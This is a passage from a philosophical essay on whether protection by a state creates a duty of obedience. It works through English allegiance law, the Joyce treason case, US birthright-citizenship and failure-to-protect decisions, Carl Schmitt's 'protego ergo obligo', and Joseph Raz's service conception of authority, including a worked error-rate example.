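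Courts looked at a ruler's actual power to decide whether he gave protection. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts the old English limits on allegiance in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), a case about citizenship by birth. The king claimed an absolute right to Normandy and Aquitaine but couldn't rule them, so people born there owed him no allegiance. Neither did a child born to enemies who were holding one of his castles. Where he did have control, almost any contact was enough to create allegiance. If a foreign woman gave birth in England and left with the baby the next day, the baby was a British subject for life. The same rule covered the children of Roma parents, even while the law ordered the Roma to leave the realm on pain of imprisonment or death.

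A night's lodging doesn't ordinarily create a duty of lifelong service, and the Roma case gives even less reason for one, because the king counted as the child's protector while threatening to jail its parents. The courts asked only whether the king controlled the place of birth, not whether he had done the child any good. This rule was workable because a birthplace is usually easy to prove, but it is a poor moral argument for a lifelong duty.

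The lifelong duty also caused trouble between states. The British navy seized sailors who had become American citizens, on the ground that they were still British subjects, and this helped cause the War of 1812. Congress declared a right to change citizenship in 1868, and Parliament let British subjects give up their allegiance in 1870.

### Serving whoever is king

During the Wars of the Roses in the fifteenth century, rival families fought over the English crown, and a man who fought for the reigning king could be declared a traitor soon afterwards if a rival took the throne. After Henry VII defeated Richard III at Bosworth in 1485, he dated his own reign from the day before the battle so that Parliament could condemn Richard's soldiers for treason.

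Ten years later Henry's Parliament passed *The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495*, which lawyers now call the Treason Act 1495. It provided that nobody who served the king "for the tyme being" in his wars could lose life or property for doing so, and that any later statute to the contrary would be void. Those who afterwards deserted their allegiance lost this protection.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act recognised a duty to serve a king who had power but no good title, or only excused people who had served one. Its preamble describes subjects as bound to defend their sovereign for the time being. William Hawkins, an eighteenth-century writer on criminal law, concluded that subjects must resist even the rightful king once he has lost the throne. Blackstone thought this confused right and wrong, since it would have given the English a duty to help Oliver Cromwell keep Charles II out of the country.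 He thought the Act excused obedience to a de facto king but did not command it.

If the river town's former lord returned, this kind of excuse would spare the residents who had stood guard for the Watch, but it would not give the Watch a right to their service.

Even as an excuse, the Act worked only if the winning side accepted it. Sir Henry Vane, who had served the Commonwealth, tried to rely on it at his trial for treason in 1662. The judges answered that Charles II had been king in fact since his father's death, although rebels had kept him from exercising his power, and Vane was beheaded. If a king in exile without an army still counts as the king in possession, the Act protects very few of the people who might need it.

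### William Joyce's passport

William Joyce, whom British listeners knew as Lord Haw-Haw, broadcast German propaganda in English during the Second World War. His case in the House of Lords, *Joyce, Appellant and Director of Public Prosecutions, Respondent* (1946), is a demanding modern test of the link between protection and allegiance because Joyce was not British. He was born in the United States in 1906 to a naturalised American father. His family took him to Ireland when he was about three, and he lived in England from about 1921 until 1939. In 1933 he obtained a British passport by stating that he was born in Galway. He renewed it twice, the second time on 24 August 1939, for a year. By 18 September he was working for German radio in Berlin.

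Prosecutors charged him with three counts of treason. Two failed because they assumed that he was a British subject. The third required only that he owed allegiance, as he had while living in England as a foreigner, so the appeal depended on whether he still owed it after he left for Germany.

Joyce's lawyers argued that a foreigner's local allegiance ends when he leaves the country, because he owes it in return for the protection of English law, which couldn't help anyone in Berlin. They said that a passport only identifies its holder. They objected that if it also preserved allegiance, a German who had passed himself off as British, travelled home on a British passport and joined the German army would be guilty of treason against Britain.

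Lord Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor, gave the majority's reasons. He began with a resolution the English judges adopted in 1707 about a foreigner who had settled in England, then went home during a war and joined the enemy, leaving his family and property behind. The judges said he could be a traitor because the Crown was still protecting what he had left. Joyce had left only parents, brothers and a sister, whom Jowitt didn't count as a family for this purpose. But Jowitt took from the resolution the principle that allegiance can continue abroad if protection does.

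Jowitt found that continuing protection in the passport. While Joyce held it, he could ask British representatives and foreign officials to treat him as a British subject. Even in Germany he could ask for help from the neutral state that looked after British interests there. It made no difference that he had lied to get the passport. Jowitt accepted that a foreigner might be able to end his allegiance after leaving, but only by some open step such as surrendering the passport, and the treason itself did not count as such a step.

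Lord Porter dissented. He agreed that a passport could prolong allegiance, but objected that the trial judge had decided himself whether Joyce's allegiance had continued. Nobody knew what had become of the passport, and Joyce might have used it to enter Germany and then thrown it away. He had taken a job with the German state and said he had meant to become a German citizen. Porter thought the duty ended if Joyce no longer kept the passport for use, and that the jury should have decided whether he did. The majority believed that the jury had understood this. Porter seems to have been right, since the judge had told both sides before their closing speeches that the jury would decide only whether Joyce had helped the enemy. The authorities hanged Joyce on 3 January 1946, four weeks before the Lords gave their reasons.

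The majority also required less protection than it first appears. Nobody showed that Britain did anything for Joyce in Berlin, and it was enough that he could have asked for help. Jowitt conceded that a state decides for itself how far to protect its citizens abroad, so Joyce owed loyalty in return for the chance of help that the Crown was free to refuse. But he had applied for the passport, whereas a subject by birth does nothing to incur allegiance, so the case has something of the "act of his own" that Hobbes required.

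The duty was also narrow. Joyce had to refrain from helping Britain's enemies in wartime, but nobody suggested that the passport obliged him to obey British directives generally while he lived in Berlin. On this reasoning, the Watch could forbid residents to broadcast for the raiders. Its gag also silences residents who merely think the wall levy is too high, which *Joyce* does not support.

### Declared out of protection

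American colonists used the exchange of loyalty for protection to justify breaking with their king. In December 1775 Parliament passed the Prohibitory Act, which let the navy seize American ships as if they belonged to open enemies. The Declaration of Independence charges that George III "has abdicated Government here, by declaring us out of his Protection", and declares the colonies free of all allegiance to the Crown.

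This charge makes protection a condition of obedience more plainly than anything in Coke or Blackstone. But it was one charge among many, and the king's supporters could answer that he had withdrawn his protection from people who were already shooting at his troops. The colonists judged the matter for themselves and then won the war. Because each side accused the other of breaking the bargain first, the dispute raises Hobbes's problem of who decides that protection has failed.

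After independence, American courts kept the English rule about birth, with the nation in the king's place. Wong Kim Ark was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents, and officials refused to let him back into the country after a visit to China. In *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), the Supreme Court held that he was a citizen under the Fourteenth Amendment, which covers people born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship*, published by the *California Law Review*, quotes the decision's central words, which grant citizenship to people born on American soil "in the allegiance and under the protection of the country".

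The same words came back into dispute in January 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to stop treating children born in the United States as citizens if their mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily and their fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, relied on Calvin's Case and Blackstone and summed up the old rule as "With protection came allegiance". On this reasoning, a child born under the nation's protection owes it allegiance and is therefore a citizen, however briefly the parents stay.

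Justice Thomas, dissenting, agreed that citizenship depends on allegiance but held that Americans had come to base it on domicile, a person's permanent home. He argued that visitors remain under the protection of their home country, which has the prior claim on their loyalty and can call on them to fight. He described Coke's principle as one of "feudal servitude", which Americans had rejected along with the king. Roberts replied that by 1688 the English already saw the tie of birth less as a duty than as a right, and that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment saw it as emancipating.

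Thomas has a point about the duty, because it would be hard to defend lifelong service to a government merely because it controlled the hospital where someone was born. But the majority used protection to give children membership of a political community and to stop a president from taking it away. Roberts was deciding who is a citizen, and he did not try to prove that citizens ought to obey the state because it protects them.

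### When the state fails to protect someone

In Coke's account, the king had a duty to protect his subjects. Under the U.S. Constitution, people usually can't hold the government to such a duty when it fails to protect them from violence.

Joshua DeShaney lived with his father in Winnebago County, Wisconsin. County social workers received several reports that the father was beating him and noted suspicious injuries, but left him with his father. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the county had not violated his constitutional rights. The Constitution forbids the state to deprive people of life or liberty without due process of law. The majority read this as a limit on the state's own actions that gives people no general right to protection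 from each other.

*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) went further. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, and under a Colorado statute the police were to arrest anyone who broke such an order. In June 1999 he took their three daughters. She called the police repeatedly and went to the station, but they did not go after him. Early the next morning he drove to the station and opened fire. The police shot him dead and found the girls' bodies in his truck. The Court held by seven to two that she had no constitutional entitlement to have the order enforced, because even a statute as firm as Colorado's left the police some discretion.

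If Gonzales had then refused to pay her taxes because the police had failed to protect her daughters, no court would have accepted that as a defence. Her obligation to pay did not depend on the state providing protection in return.

These decisions interpret one clause of one constitution, and a legislature can give people a right to sue when the police fail to protect them. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights said the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. A person who wins such a case may get compensation but still has to obey the law.

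### What the law makes of protection

Courts don't make each person's obedience conditional on her own safety. They come closest to doing so when a ruler loses control of a whole territory, as the English kings did in Normandy. Hobbes set much the same limit on obedience.

Within territory that the state does control, American courts mostly treat protection as a public good. In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), the District's highest local court held that the police owe their services to the public at large and, without some special relationship, to no particular person. The practical case for this is that a police force with two emergencies and one car has to choose between them, and it could hardly do so if each caller had an enforceable claim to the car. But if the state owes protection to the public as a whole, it is less obvious why one badly protected member of the public owes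 the state obedience in return. She might owe her neighbours a fair share of the cost, but that is a different argument, and it is not found in the law of allegiance.

On a less flattering reading, protection is a justification that lawyers supply after the fact for duties the state would impose anyway. The example of the baby who leaves the next day supports this reading. So does Joyce's case, since the Crown, once it wanted to try him, could count his passport as protection without showing that Britain had done anything for him in Berlin. The reading doesn't explain why the judges refused the king the allegiance of people born where he had no power. But it seems closest to the truth for the individual resident, because her legal duties stay the same however well or badly the state protects her.

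The Court in *DeShaney* allowed one exception. A state that locks someone up must keep him reasonably safe, because it has stopped him from looking after himself. Justice Brennan, dissenting, wanted to extend this reasoning. He argued that Wisconsin had told everyone who suspected child abuse to report it to the county, and that people who had done so would naturally leave the matter there, so the state had cut Joshua off from other help. The Watch does something similar when it forbids residents to hire other guards. If raiders then burn down a house, its owner has good grounds for saying that the Watch owed protection to her as well as to the town.

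## Schmitt: "I protect, therefore I oblige"

The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) made the exchange of protection for obedience the first principle of the state. His Latin motto for it, *protego ergo obligo* ("I protect, therefore I oblige"), appears in *The Concept of the Political* (2007), the English edition of an essay he published in 1927 and expanded in 1932. English judges had used protection to decide whose subject a person was, while Schmitt used it to argue that whoever protects a people may name its enemies.

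He wrote the essay under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the First World War and Hitler, when extremists on the left and right were using elections to try to bring it down. In May 1933 he joined the Nazi Party.

### Friend and enemy

Schmitt starts by asking what makes a dispute political. The basic distinction in morality, he says, is between good and evil, in aesthetics between beautiful and ugly, in economics between profitable and unprofitable, and in politics between friend and enemy. For Schmitt, an enemy is a stranger so alien to a group's way of life that in an extreme case the two might fight to the death. He doesn't have to be wicked, and trading with him may even be profitable.

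Schmitt uses "enemy" only for the enemy of a whole people. Latin has one word for a public enemy, *hostis*, and another for a private one, *inimicus*. The Latin Gospels tell Christians to love their *inimici*, and Schmitt points out that no Christian ever took this as a reason to surrender Europe to the Turks.

Any quarrel can become political if it grows bitter enough. A church or trade union becomes a political body once it can send its members to war or forbid them to fight. Even pacifists would become political if they hated war enough to fight non-pacifists. A complaint about taxes in the river town is therefore an economic matter at first, but it becomes political if it splits the residents into hostile camps.

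Schmitt denies that he is recommending war and says avoiding it may be the sensible policy. But he thinks the words "friend" and "enemy" get their meaning from the real possibility of killing. He says a world permanently at peace, with no enemies left, would have no politics and would have "neither protection nor obedience".

### Who decides in an emergency

On Schmitt's account, only the people involved can judge whether a stranger threatens their group's way of life, and the state decides for them. No general rule or neutral judge can settle the question. Because the state may declare war, it may also demand that its members be ready to die and to kill.

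The British theorists Harold Laski and G. D. H. Cole had argued that the state is one of many associations people belong to, alongside churches and unions, and that people decide case by case when their loyalties clash. Laski often pointed out that Bismarck's government had failed to break either the Catholic Church or the German socialists. Schmitt agreed with much of this, but answered that neither the Church nor the unions could have stopped Bismarck from going to war, and that whoever makes the final decision on war is sovereign, however little else it controls. If the unions could block a war but couldn't declare one, he thought, the country would have no sovereign.

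Schmitt had already connected sovereignty with emergencies in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. An exception is a situation that the ordinary law can't deal with, and the sovereign decides whether one has arisen and what to do about it. Polzin, in *The Beginning of the Search for the Eternal Truth of the State*, traces the groundwork for this definition to Schmitt's early career as a criminal lawyer in Strasbourg and Munich.

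Schmitt argues that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, so someone has to create those conditions before the rules can apply. A right to a trial is of little use while gunmen hold the courthouse. He concludes that a state must sometimes name enemies among its own people, as the Greek republics and Rome did by formal declaration. He is surely right that law depends on some order. But Article 48 of the Weimar constitution gave the president emergency powers, so a legal system can provide for emergencies in advance and specify who may act in them.

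### The cogito of the state

Descartes, looking for something he couldn't doubt, arrived at *cogito ergo sum*, "I think, therefore I am". Schmitt writes that "the protego ergo obligo is the cogito ergo sum of the state", meaning that a political theory has to begin there. His examples of obedience in return for protection are lords and vassals, patrons and clients, and the protectorates of international law. He also appeals to Hobbes's experience of civil war. When an organised party protects its members better than the state does, he argues, the state becomes an annex of the party, and every citizen "knows whom he has to obey".

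Comparing the motto to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" makes it seem more certain than it is. Anyone who doubts that he is thinking proves that he is, but a resident who doubts that she owes the Watch obedience doesn't thereby prove that she owes it. Descartes's inference also concerns only one person, who both thinks and exists, while in Schmitt's one person protects and another acquires the duty, so something has to connect them. Hobbes connected them with a promise and Coke with the law of nature. Schmitt offers only examples, and not all of them help him, because a vassal did homage to his lord, which is the kind of "act of his own" that Hobbes asked for.

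Schmitt argues that if a people is too afraid of the risks of politics, another people will take on those risks, protect it from foreign enemies and rule it, and "the protector then decides who the enemy is". In his view, a people that lets someone else make this decision is no longer politically free. He was writing in Germany, which the victors of 1918 had disarmed, and he thought it ludicrous to suppose that a defenceless people has only friends.

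Schmitt was just as sceptical of the Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as a tool of national policy. Each state kept the right to defend itself and to judge when it was doing so. He thought these reservations gave the treaty its real content, because a state that still decides when it is under attack hasn't given up much.

The corollary makes sense as a description of what a protected town can't prevent. A town that can't fight has to live with its guards' choice of whom to fight, and the Watch might ignore the raiders one autumn and pick a quarrel with a peaceful village upstream. It doesn't follow that the residents ought to regard the villagers as enemies, or that a miller does wrong by continuing to buy their grain. Schmitt moves from the protector's power to choose an enemy to a right to choose one on other people's behalf, and he gives no argument for that step.

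### What Schmitt changes in Hobbes

Schmitt presents the motto as Hobbes's own discovery. In his 1932 notes on the essay, the political philosopher Leo Strauss saw how far Schmitt had moved from Hobbes. Hobbes imagined a war among individuals, who set up a state to stay alive, whereas Schmitt's war is between groups and no sovereign ends it. Strauss pointed out that Hobbes was lenient towards soldiers who run away, while Schmitt's state can order them to stay and die. He concluded that Hobbes was the founder of liberalism and, in Schmitt's sense, "the antipolitical thinker".

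The two men also disagree about what a ruler protects. Hobbes thinks it is chiefly each subject's life, while Schmitt thinks it is a people's "form of existence". If the Watch sends a resident out to be killed by the raiders, she loses the protection that Hobbes's bargain was supposed to secure, but Schmitt could say that the Watch has still protected her town. That makes it harder to explain why she owes the Watch anything. The benefit to the town might give her a duty if, for example, she owed her neighbours a share of the danger, but that would be a moral principle. Schmitt insists that no principle or ideal can justify people in killing one another, and that only a threat to their existence can. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse called this "justification by mere existence". A member of a threatened group could accept the fact that it will fight and still ask why she has to take part.

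Her consent doesn't matter much either. Collison (2020), in *The Structures of Authority and Political Use of Religious Practices*, finds that in Schmitt's writings on democracy from 1923 to 1932 authority depends on acclamation, in which a crowd shouts its assent. This differs from legal or contractual consent. The crowd can answer yes or no, but somebody else asks the question. On this account, a resident who withholds her agreement by standing silent while the market square cheers for the Watch still owes the same obedience. Hobbes at least thought he had to presume she had promised something. For Schmitt, her duty follows from the protector's having decided who the enemy is and kept him out.

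### The private conscience

Schmitt returned to the subject in *The Leviathan in the State Theory of Thomas Hobbes* (1938). He kept Hobbes's condition, writing that when protection ceases, "every obligation to obey ceases". But he mainly wanted to explain why the powerful state that Hobbes designed had decayed, and he blamed Hobbes for leaving people free to believe what they liked in private, even though the sovereign decided what they must profess in public, including whether a miracle had happened. Schmitt called this reservation "the seed of death" that destroyed Leviathan from within. He thought that people who may judge the state in private will eventually resist it, and that groups will fight to control it as a machine for getting what they want.

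The book is also antisemitic. Schmitt accused the philosopher Spinoza, whom he called the "first liberal Jew", of exploiting Hobbes's reservation and putting private freedom ahead of public authority. Fischer (2010), in *Hobbes, Schmitt, and the paradox of religious liberality*, replies that Hobbes may have meant to leave people as much freedom as he could without risking civil war. Fischer thinks only totalitarian control of society could satisfy someone who objects to a belief being out of the state's reach. This criticism bears directly on the argument from protection, because a resident who thinks the captain of the Watch is a fool, and keeps it to herself, doesn't make the town any less safe from raiders.

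Stanton (2011), in *Hobbes and Schmitt*, criticises Schmitt differently, arguing that the individualism Schmitt blamed was never really in Hobbes. In Stanton's reading, Hobbes thought that separate individuals become one people by thinking of themselves as if they had bound themselves by contract, not by actually meeting and making one. He sees the freedom of private conscience as a concession to a country that had just been through a civil war. Hobbes hoped that good teaching would make private differences fade and lead everyone to follow a common "publique Conscience".

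Stanton corrects Schmitt on a point of diagnosis but largely defends his picture of Hobbes against critics such as Ulrich Steinvorth, who think Schmitt ignored the rights Hobbes leaves to individuals. Stanton may well be right about the teaching. But Hobbes doesn't present the right of self-defence as a temporary concession, and Hobbes and Schmitt still differ greatly on this point.

Stanton also explains how protection and obedience reinforce each other. People follow a ruler with a reputation for power, and their support makes him more powerful, so he can protect them better and attract more followers. This works only if the subjects see themselves as repaying a benefit. It is a plausible account of how a protector becomes established. But a reputation can be false. A Watch could start the same process without having protected anyone, by taking credit for a flood that had kept the raiders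 away.

### "The Führer protects the law"

Schmitt had by then applied his theory to a real case. On 30 June 1934 and over the next few days, Hitler had scores of supposed opponents killed without trial. The dead included Ernst Röhm, the head of the Nazi stormtroopers, and Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor. Hitler defended the killings in a speech to parliament on 13 July. Schmitt's article about the speech, "Der Führer schützt das Recht" (*The Führer Protects the Law*, 1934), appeared in a leading law journal on 1 August.

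The article gave the killings a legal justification. Schmitt argued that a leader is also his people's supreme judge, so Hitler had needed no court. According to JUSTICE, a legal magazine, Schmitt praised him for keeping to a "substantive law that is not cut off from morality and justice". The magazine adds that Schmitt had been counsel to the two governments before Hitler's. Schleicher, whose murder Schmitt was now defending, had led the second.

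"The Führer Protects the Law" uses protection to justify killing some of the people the state was supposed to keep safe. Hitler named the enemies, had them killed, and then, as supreme judge, could judge whether he had been right. It is also hard to see why the danger ruled out trials, since Hitler's government controlled the police and the prisons. Hobbes would not have called the killings unjust to the victims, but he would have allowed the victims to fight back.

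The political scientist George Schwab, who translated *The Concept of the Political*, defends the earlier Schmitt against the charge that he prepared the way for Hitler. In 1932 Schmitt argued that parties bent on destroying the constitution shouldn't be allowed to compete for power, which would have excluded the Nazis as well as the Communists. Vagts (2012), who translated the 1934 article, thinks that some of Schmitt's writing from the Nazi years can be set aside but that this article belongs to his basic teaching on emergencies.

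Both of them could be right. Schmitt's theory requires that someone decide who the enemy is, but restricts the choice very little. He could use it in 1932 to urge the president to act against the Nazis, and in 1934 to approve of Hitler's actions against his own rivals.

### A prediction or a duty?

One can read *protego ergo obligo* as a descriptive claim that states lose people's obedience when they stop protecting them. This is often true, and Schmitt had good reason to notice it while the Weimar Republic was collapsing. But there are exceptions, such as the English royalists who refused the Engagement and stayed loyal to an exiled king who could do nothing for them. The claim also needs a test of protection that doesn't depend on obedience, since otherwise any state that people still obey will count as protecting them.

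Even a perfect prediction wouldn't establish a duty. A baker whose bread gets worse will lose customers, but they didn't owe him their business while it was good. When Schmitt says that the citizen of a collapsing state knows whom he "has to obey", he may only mean that the citizen knows who can hurt him and who can keep him safe. The cashier with a gun pointed at her also knew who could hurt her, and she had no duty to obey the gunman.

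As a justification, the motto is circular. The Watch may give orders because it protects the town from its enemies, but it also decides who those enemies are. It therefore decides whether there is any danger to protect the town from, and so whether it is entitled to obedience. On Hobbes's account, a resident could at least see for herself when protection had plainly failed, but if she tells Schmitt's Watch that the danger has passed, it can reply that she is helping the enemy.

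Schmitt says that the enemy must be "real" and that people can recognise him "correctly", which implies that a protector can misidentify the enemy. But he allows no neutral judge of the matter, so nobody could hold the protector accountable for the mistake.

A defender can reply that someone has to decide. If riders appear on the far bank at dusk, the town can't hold a hearing on whether they are raiders, and a protector that must first prove its case will often be too late. This is a good reason to let the Watch act first, but it should still have to answer for what it did. The residents could obey the curfew tonight and make the captain justify it at a town meeting next week. Schmitt's writings on the exception show that rules can't foresee every danger, but most dangers eventually end, and a court or an assembly can then review what happened.

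A defender of Schmitt could cite Schwab, who thinks Weimar fell partly because its leaders wouldn't treat the Nazis as enemies. Schwab also notes that West Germany's constitution lets the state outlaw parties hostile to it. But a court makes that decision, so a state can defend itself against internal enemies without letting the government alone decide who they are.

Schmitt's best reply is probably that every state does this, and that liberal ones are less honest about it. He argues in the 1932 essay that a state which fights "for humanity" claims the word in order to deny it to its opponent, and that the rule of law always means the rule of the people who make and apply it. These arguments have force, but "protection" can be used as a weapon just as "humanity" and "justice" can, and one of Schmitt's own footnotes gives an example. The German emperor once made payments to the Turkish sultan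 that the sultan called tribute and the emperor called a pension. Schmitt cites the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin's observation that people mostly pay such pensions to be safe from the protector himself. A reader as suspicious as Schmitt ought to ask whether the Watch's levy is a payment of that kind before agreeing that she owes it.

### The Watch names its enemies

If the motto is only a description, it gives residents no duty to obey any of the four orders. The Watch can infer from it that residents will probably stop obeying if the raids come back.

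As a justification, it appears to license all four. The curfew and the wall levy are the clearest cases, because the Watch has named the raiders as the enemy and both orders are part of the fight against them. It doesn't matter whether the wall is a good one, because a resident who thinks it is too short has no standing to say what the town's defence needs.

Schmitt would take the guard ban very seriously, because a second armed company might choose different enemies, or refuse to fight the ones the Watch had chosen, and the town would then no longer be a single political body. Yet his remarks on parties and failing states imply that if the company across the river protected people better, residents should obey it instead. His motto therefore gives the Watch a reason to suppress its rivals but no claim against a rival that beats it, since its answer to the particularity problem is that residents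 should obey whichever company is winning.

Schmitt says that a sovereign doesn't have to control every part of people's lives or abolish every other organisation, so the Watch could leave the newspaper alone in ordinary times. Justifying the gag requires the further step that the Watch decides when times are no longer ordinary. Once it declares that the editor's articles about the levy are dividing the town while raiders threaten it, she is an internal enemy and may lose her protection as well as her right to publish.

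## Raz: authority as a service to those who obey

Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a legal philosopher who taught at Oxford and Columbia, held that a ruler has legitimate authority when obedience helps people do what they already have good reason to do. He called this the service conception of authority. Schmitt let the protector decide what counted as a danger and gave the people under it no standing to disagree. Raz starts from those people's own reasons, so an effective protector may have authority over them, but that authority has to be justified separately for each kind of order.

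Raz set out the theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He restated it and answered some of its critics in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

### The arbitrator

One of Raz's models of authority is an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours in the river town ask one to settle a quarrel about a fence. He ought to decide on the basis of reasons that already apply to them, such as the terms of the deed and who paid for the posts. Raz generalises this. Under his dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects and bear on what it tells them to do. Those reasons include people's duties to others as well as their own interests. Placani (2021) points out in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that an authority may serve these reasons indirectly, for instance by attending to the needs of its own bureaucracy. But a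 captain who imposed a curfew so that his men could have the tavern to themselves would violate the thesis, even if the curfew happened to make people safer.

The normal justification thesis is Raz's main test of legitimacy. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the other would probably conform better to the reasons that apply to her by accepting his directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself. Raz originally wrote "comply", but Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, prefers "conform", relying on a distinction Raz himself drew. In Hershovitz's example, Aaron has a reason to visit his grandmother in hospital, but goes only because he hopes to run into a woman he has a crush on. He conforms to his reason, because he does what it requires, but he doesn't comply with it, because it isn't why he went. In the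 same way, a resident who stays indoors on the Watch's orders conforms to her reasons for avoiding raiders.

Raz derives the pre-emption thesis from these two. A legitimate directive gives people a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of the reasons they would otherwise weigh. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, compares a colleague's request to attend a meeting with a boss's order to attend it. You can weigh the request against your other work, but the order settles the matter, at least as far as your job is concerned. Raz argues that without replacement people would count the same reasons twice. The Watch has already considered how close the raiders are and how much people dislike staying in. If a resident counts the raiders again on top of the order, she overstates the case for staying in, and if she counts her dislike again, she understates it. She may still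 think about both, as long as she doesn't act on them. Her duty is therefore content-independent within limits, although the order ought to rest on reasons about its content.

### When to decide for oneself

Under Raz's independence condition, authority extends only to matters on which getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Raz therefore doesn't think a government would gain the authority to choose young people's careers, even if it had enough data to choose better than they could. Kirby connects this condition with Raz's idea of autonomy, in which people partly create what is valuable for them by choosing their own projects and relationships. A resident has no duty to marry the man the captain picks for her, even if the captain would pick better than she would.

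An order can pass this test more easily for some people than for others. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, but the ban might fail the test for a member for whom making that decision was an important exercise of autonomy.

The 2006 article also makes a knowability condition explicit. Authority is supposed to help people conform to reason, and they can't reliably use its help unless they can find out who has authority and what it has ordered. Raz concludes that legitimate authority must be recognisable as legitimate. Suppose a hermit upriver always knows where the raiders are, but the townspeople have every reason to think he is mad. They would do better by obeying him, yet he has no authority over them. The condition is met if an inquiry suited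 to the importance of the matter would give people the knowledge they need, even if they never make the inquiry. That knowledge may be much harder to get when the authority is an AI system.

### Authority in pieces

Because the test compares an authority with a particular person on a particular subject, the same body can have authority over one person and not another. Hershovitz describes two patients. Andy knows nothing about medicine and will do better by taking whatever Eboo, a doctor, prescribes, so Eboo has authority over him on that subject. Dave is also a doctor, and his mother, who likes to give folk remedies, has no authority over which medicine he takes. Eboo might have authority over Dave even if Dave knows slightly more about the illness, because Dave's feelings about being ill may distort his judgement.

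Raz applies the same reasoning to the law. A pharmacologist may know enough about drugs to have no duty to follow the state's rules on which are safe to take, but she is no expert on building codes and should follow those. A state claims authority over everyone on everything it regulates, and in Raz's view it usually has much less. Quigley (2023) observes in *Against Deference to Authority* that this lets Raz sidestep the philosophical anarchists' argument that no state can give all its subjects a general duty to obey. He can agree with them and still hold that most people in a decent state ought to obey many of its laws.

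An authority without expertise can also pass the test, because people need authorities to solve coordination problems, in which most of them have good reason to do whatever most of the others will do. For example, it hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, provided they all choose the same one, so the official who picks the left needs no special insight into which side is better. But she needs de facto power, because a rule to drive on the left helps a driver only if the oncoming drivers follow it too. If everybody else ignored her, a driver who obeyed would be in serious danger, and she would have no authority over him however sensible her rule was.

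Power of this kind is not enough either. A tyranny can coordinate people through fear, as Quigley points out, and can coordinate them on evil projects. Its subjects don't conform better to reason by joining in such projects.

Raz can therefore give the usual reply, that the town needs a single coordinator, to the resident who would rather support the cheaper company across the river. The reply covers only orders that work by coordinating people, and it would favour the other company as soon as most residents followed that one instead. Critics have complained that the service conception leaves out any special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply one. As Kirby explains, he lets consent make the difference only for a government that nearly meets the other conditions anyway, so the promise to obey, which created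 the duty in Hobbes's theory, adds very little in Raz's.

### Ninety against seventy

The normal justification thesis involves a comparison of error rates, and an example with numbers makes it easier to see when deference pays. Suppose the town has 100 alarms, and each time the Watch and one resident separately judge whether raiders are really coming. The Watch is right 90 times and the resident 70. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Of the 90 alarms that the Watch judges correctly, she judges 70 percent correctly, which is 63, and the rest follow in the same way:

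| | Resident right | Resident wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Watch right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Watch wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The resident and the Watch disagree in 34 cases, and the Watch is right in 27 of them. If she defers every time, she acts correctly 90 times. If she overrides the Watch whenever they disagree, she is right in only 7 of those 34 cases, and her total falls to 70, the same as without the Watch. If she tosses a coin at each disagreement, she can expect to be right about 80 times.

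In a passage that Quigley quotes, Raz argues against merely giving the authority's opinion extra weight. Someone might give it, say, 20 percent more weight than it seems to deserve, and follow her own judgement when that still points the other way. When she agrees with the authority, she makes mistakes only as often as it does, but when she still disagrees, she is less reliable than it is. She would do better to defer in those cases too, unless she has further information about which of them is likely to be right.

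Such information can make a large difference. Suppose she can recognise 5 of the Watch's 7 errors and never mistakes one of its successes for an error. If she defers in every other case, she acts correctly 95 times, more often than the Watch. Each time she wrongly overrides the Watch, that number falls by one, so five such mistakes bring her back to 90. Overriding the Watch improves her record only if she is right more than half the times she does it.

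Raz allows for this by distinguishing clear mistakes from great ones. In *The Morality of Freedom* he imagines adding up some thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong, though it may be wrong by very little. A total that is wrong by thousands may look plausible until somebody adds the numbers again. Directives may lose their force when they are clearly mistaken, because people can see this without redoing the authority's work. If every great mistake also removed that force, people would have to redo the work each time to check for one. If the Watch announces that raiders are coming by boat while the river is frozen, a resident can ignore it without knowing anything about raiders.

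Quigley argues that most interesting mistakes fall between the obvious and the hidden. In one of his cases, a government has sensibly restricted travel between districts during a pandemic, and a man's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a boundary. The man is no expert on epidemics, but he knows that any boundary is partly arbitrary, and he knows much more about his relative than the government does. Quigley also cites the American public health agency that in early 2020 advised the public against masks while reserving them for medical staff. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical training, saw that this advice was inconsistent and that fear of a shortage would explain it better. When an order is suspicious in this way, Quigley thinks people should weigh all the reasons they have, which is what a pre-emptive reason was supposed to prevent. He suggests replacing pre-emption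 with a habit of obedience, which people follow automatically until something unusual makes them stop and think.

Raz worried about bias. People who want to go out tonight are good at finding flaws in a curfew, and they may be just as biased about whether those flaws are real. Quigley answers that they can hold themselves to a higher standard, for instance by disobeying only when they are at least 75 percent sure. This seems right, and the arithmetic supports it for anyone whose confidence roughly matches how often she is right. Quigley's answer also leaves most of Raz's practical advice in place, because in ordinary disagreements the resident should still do what the Watch says.

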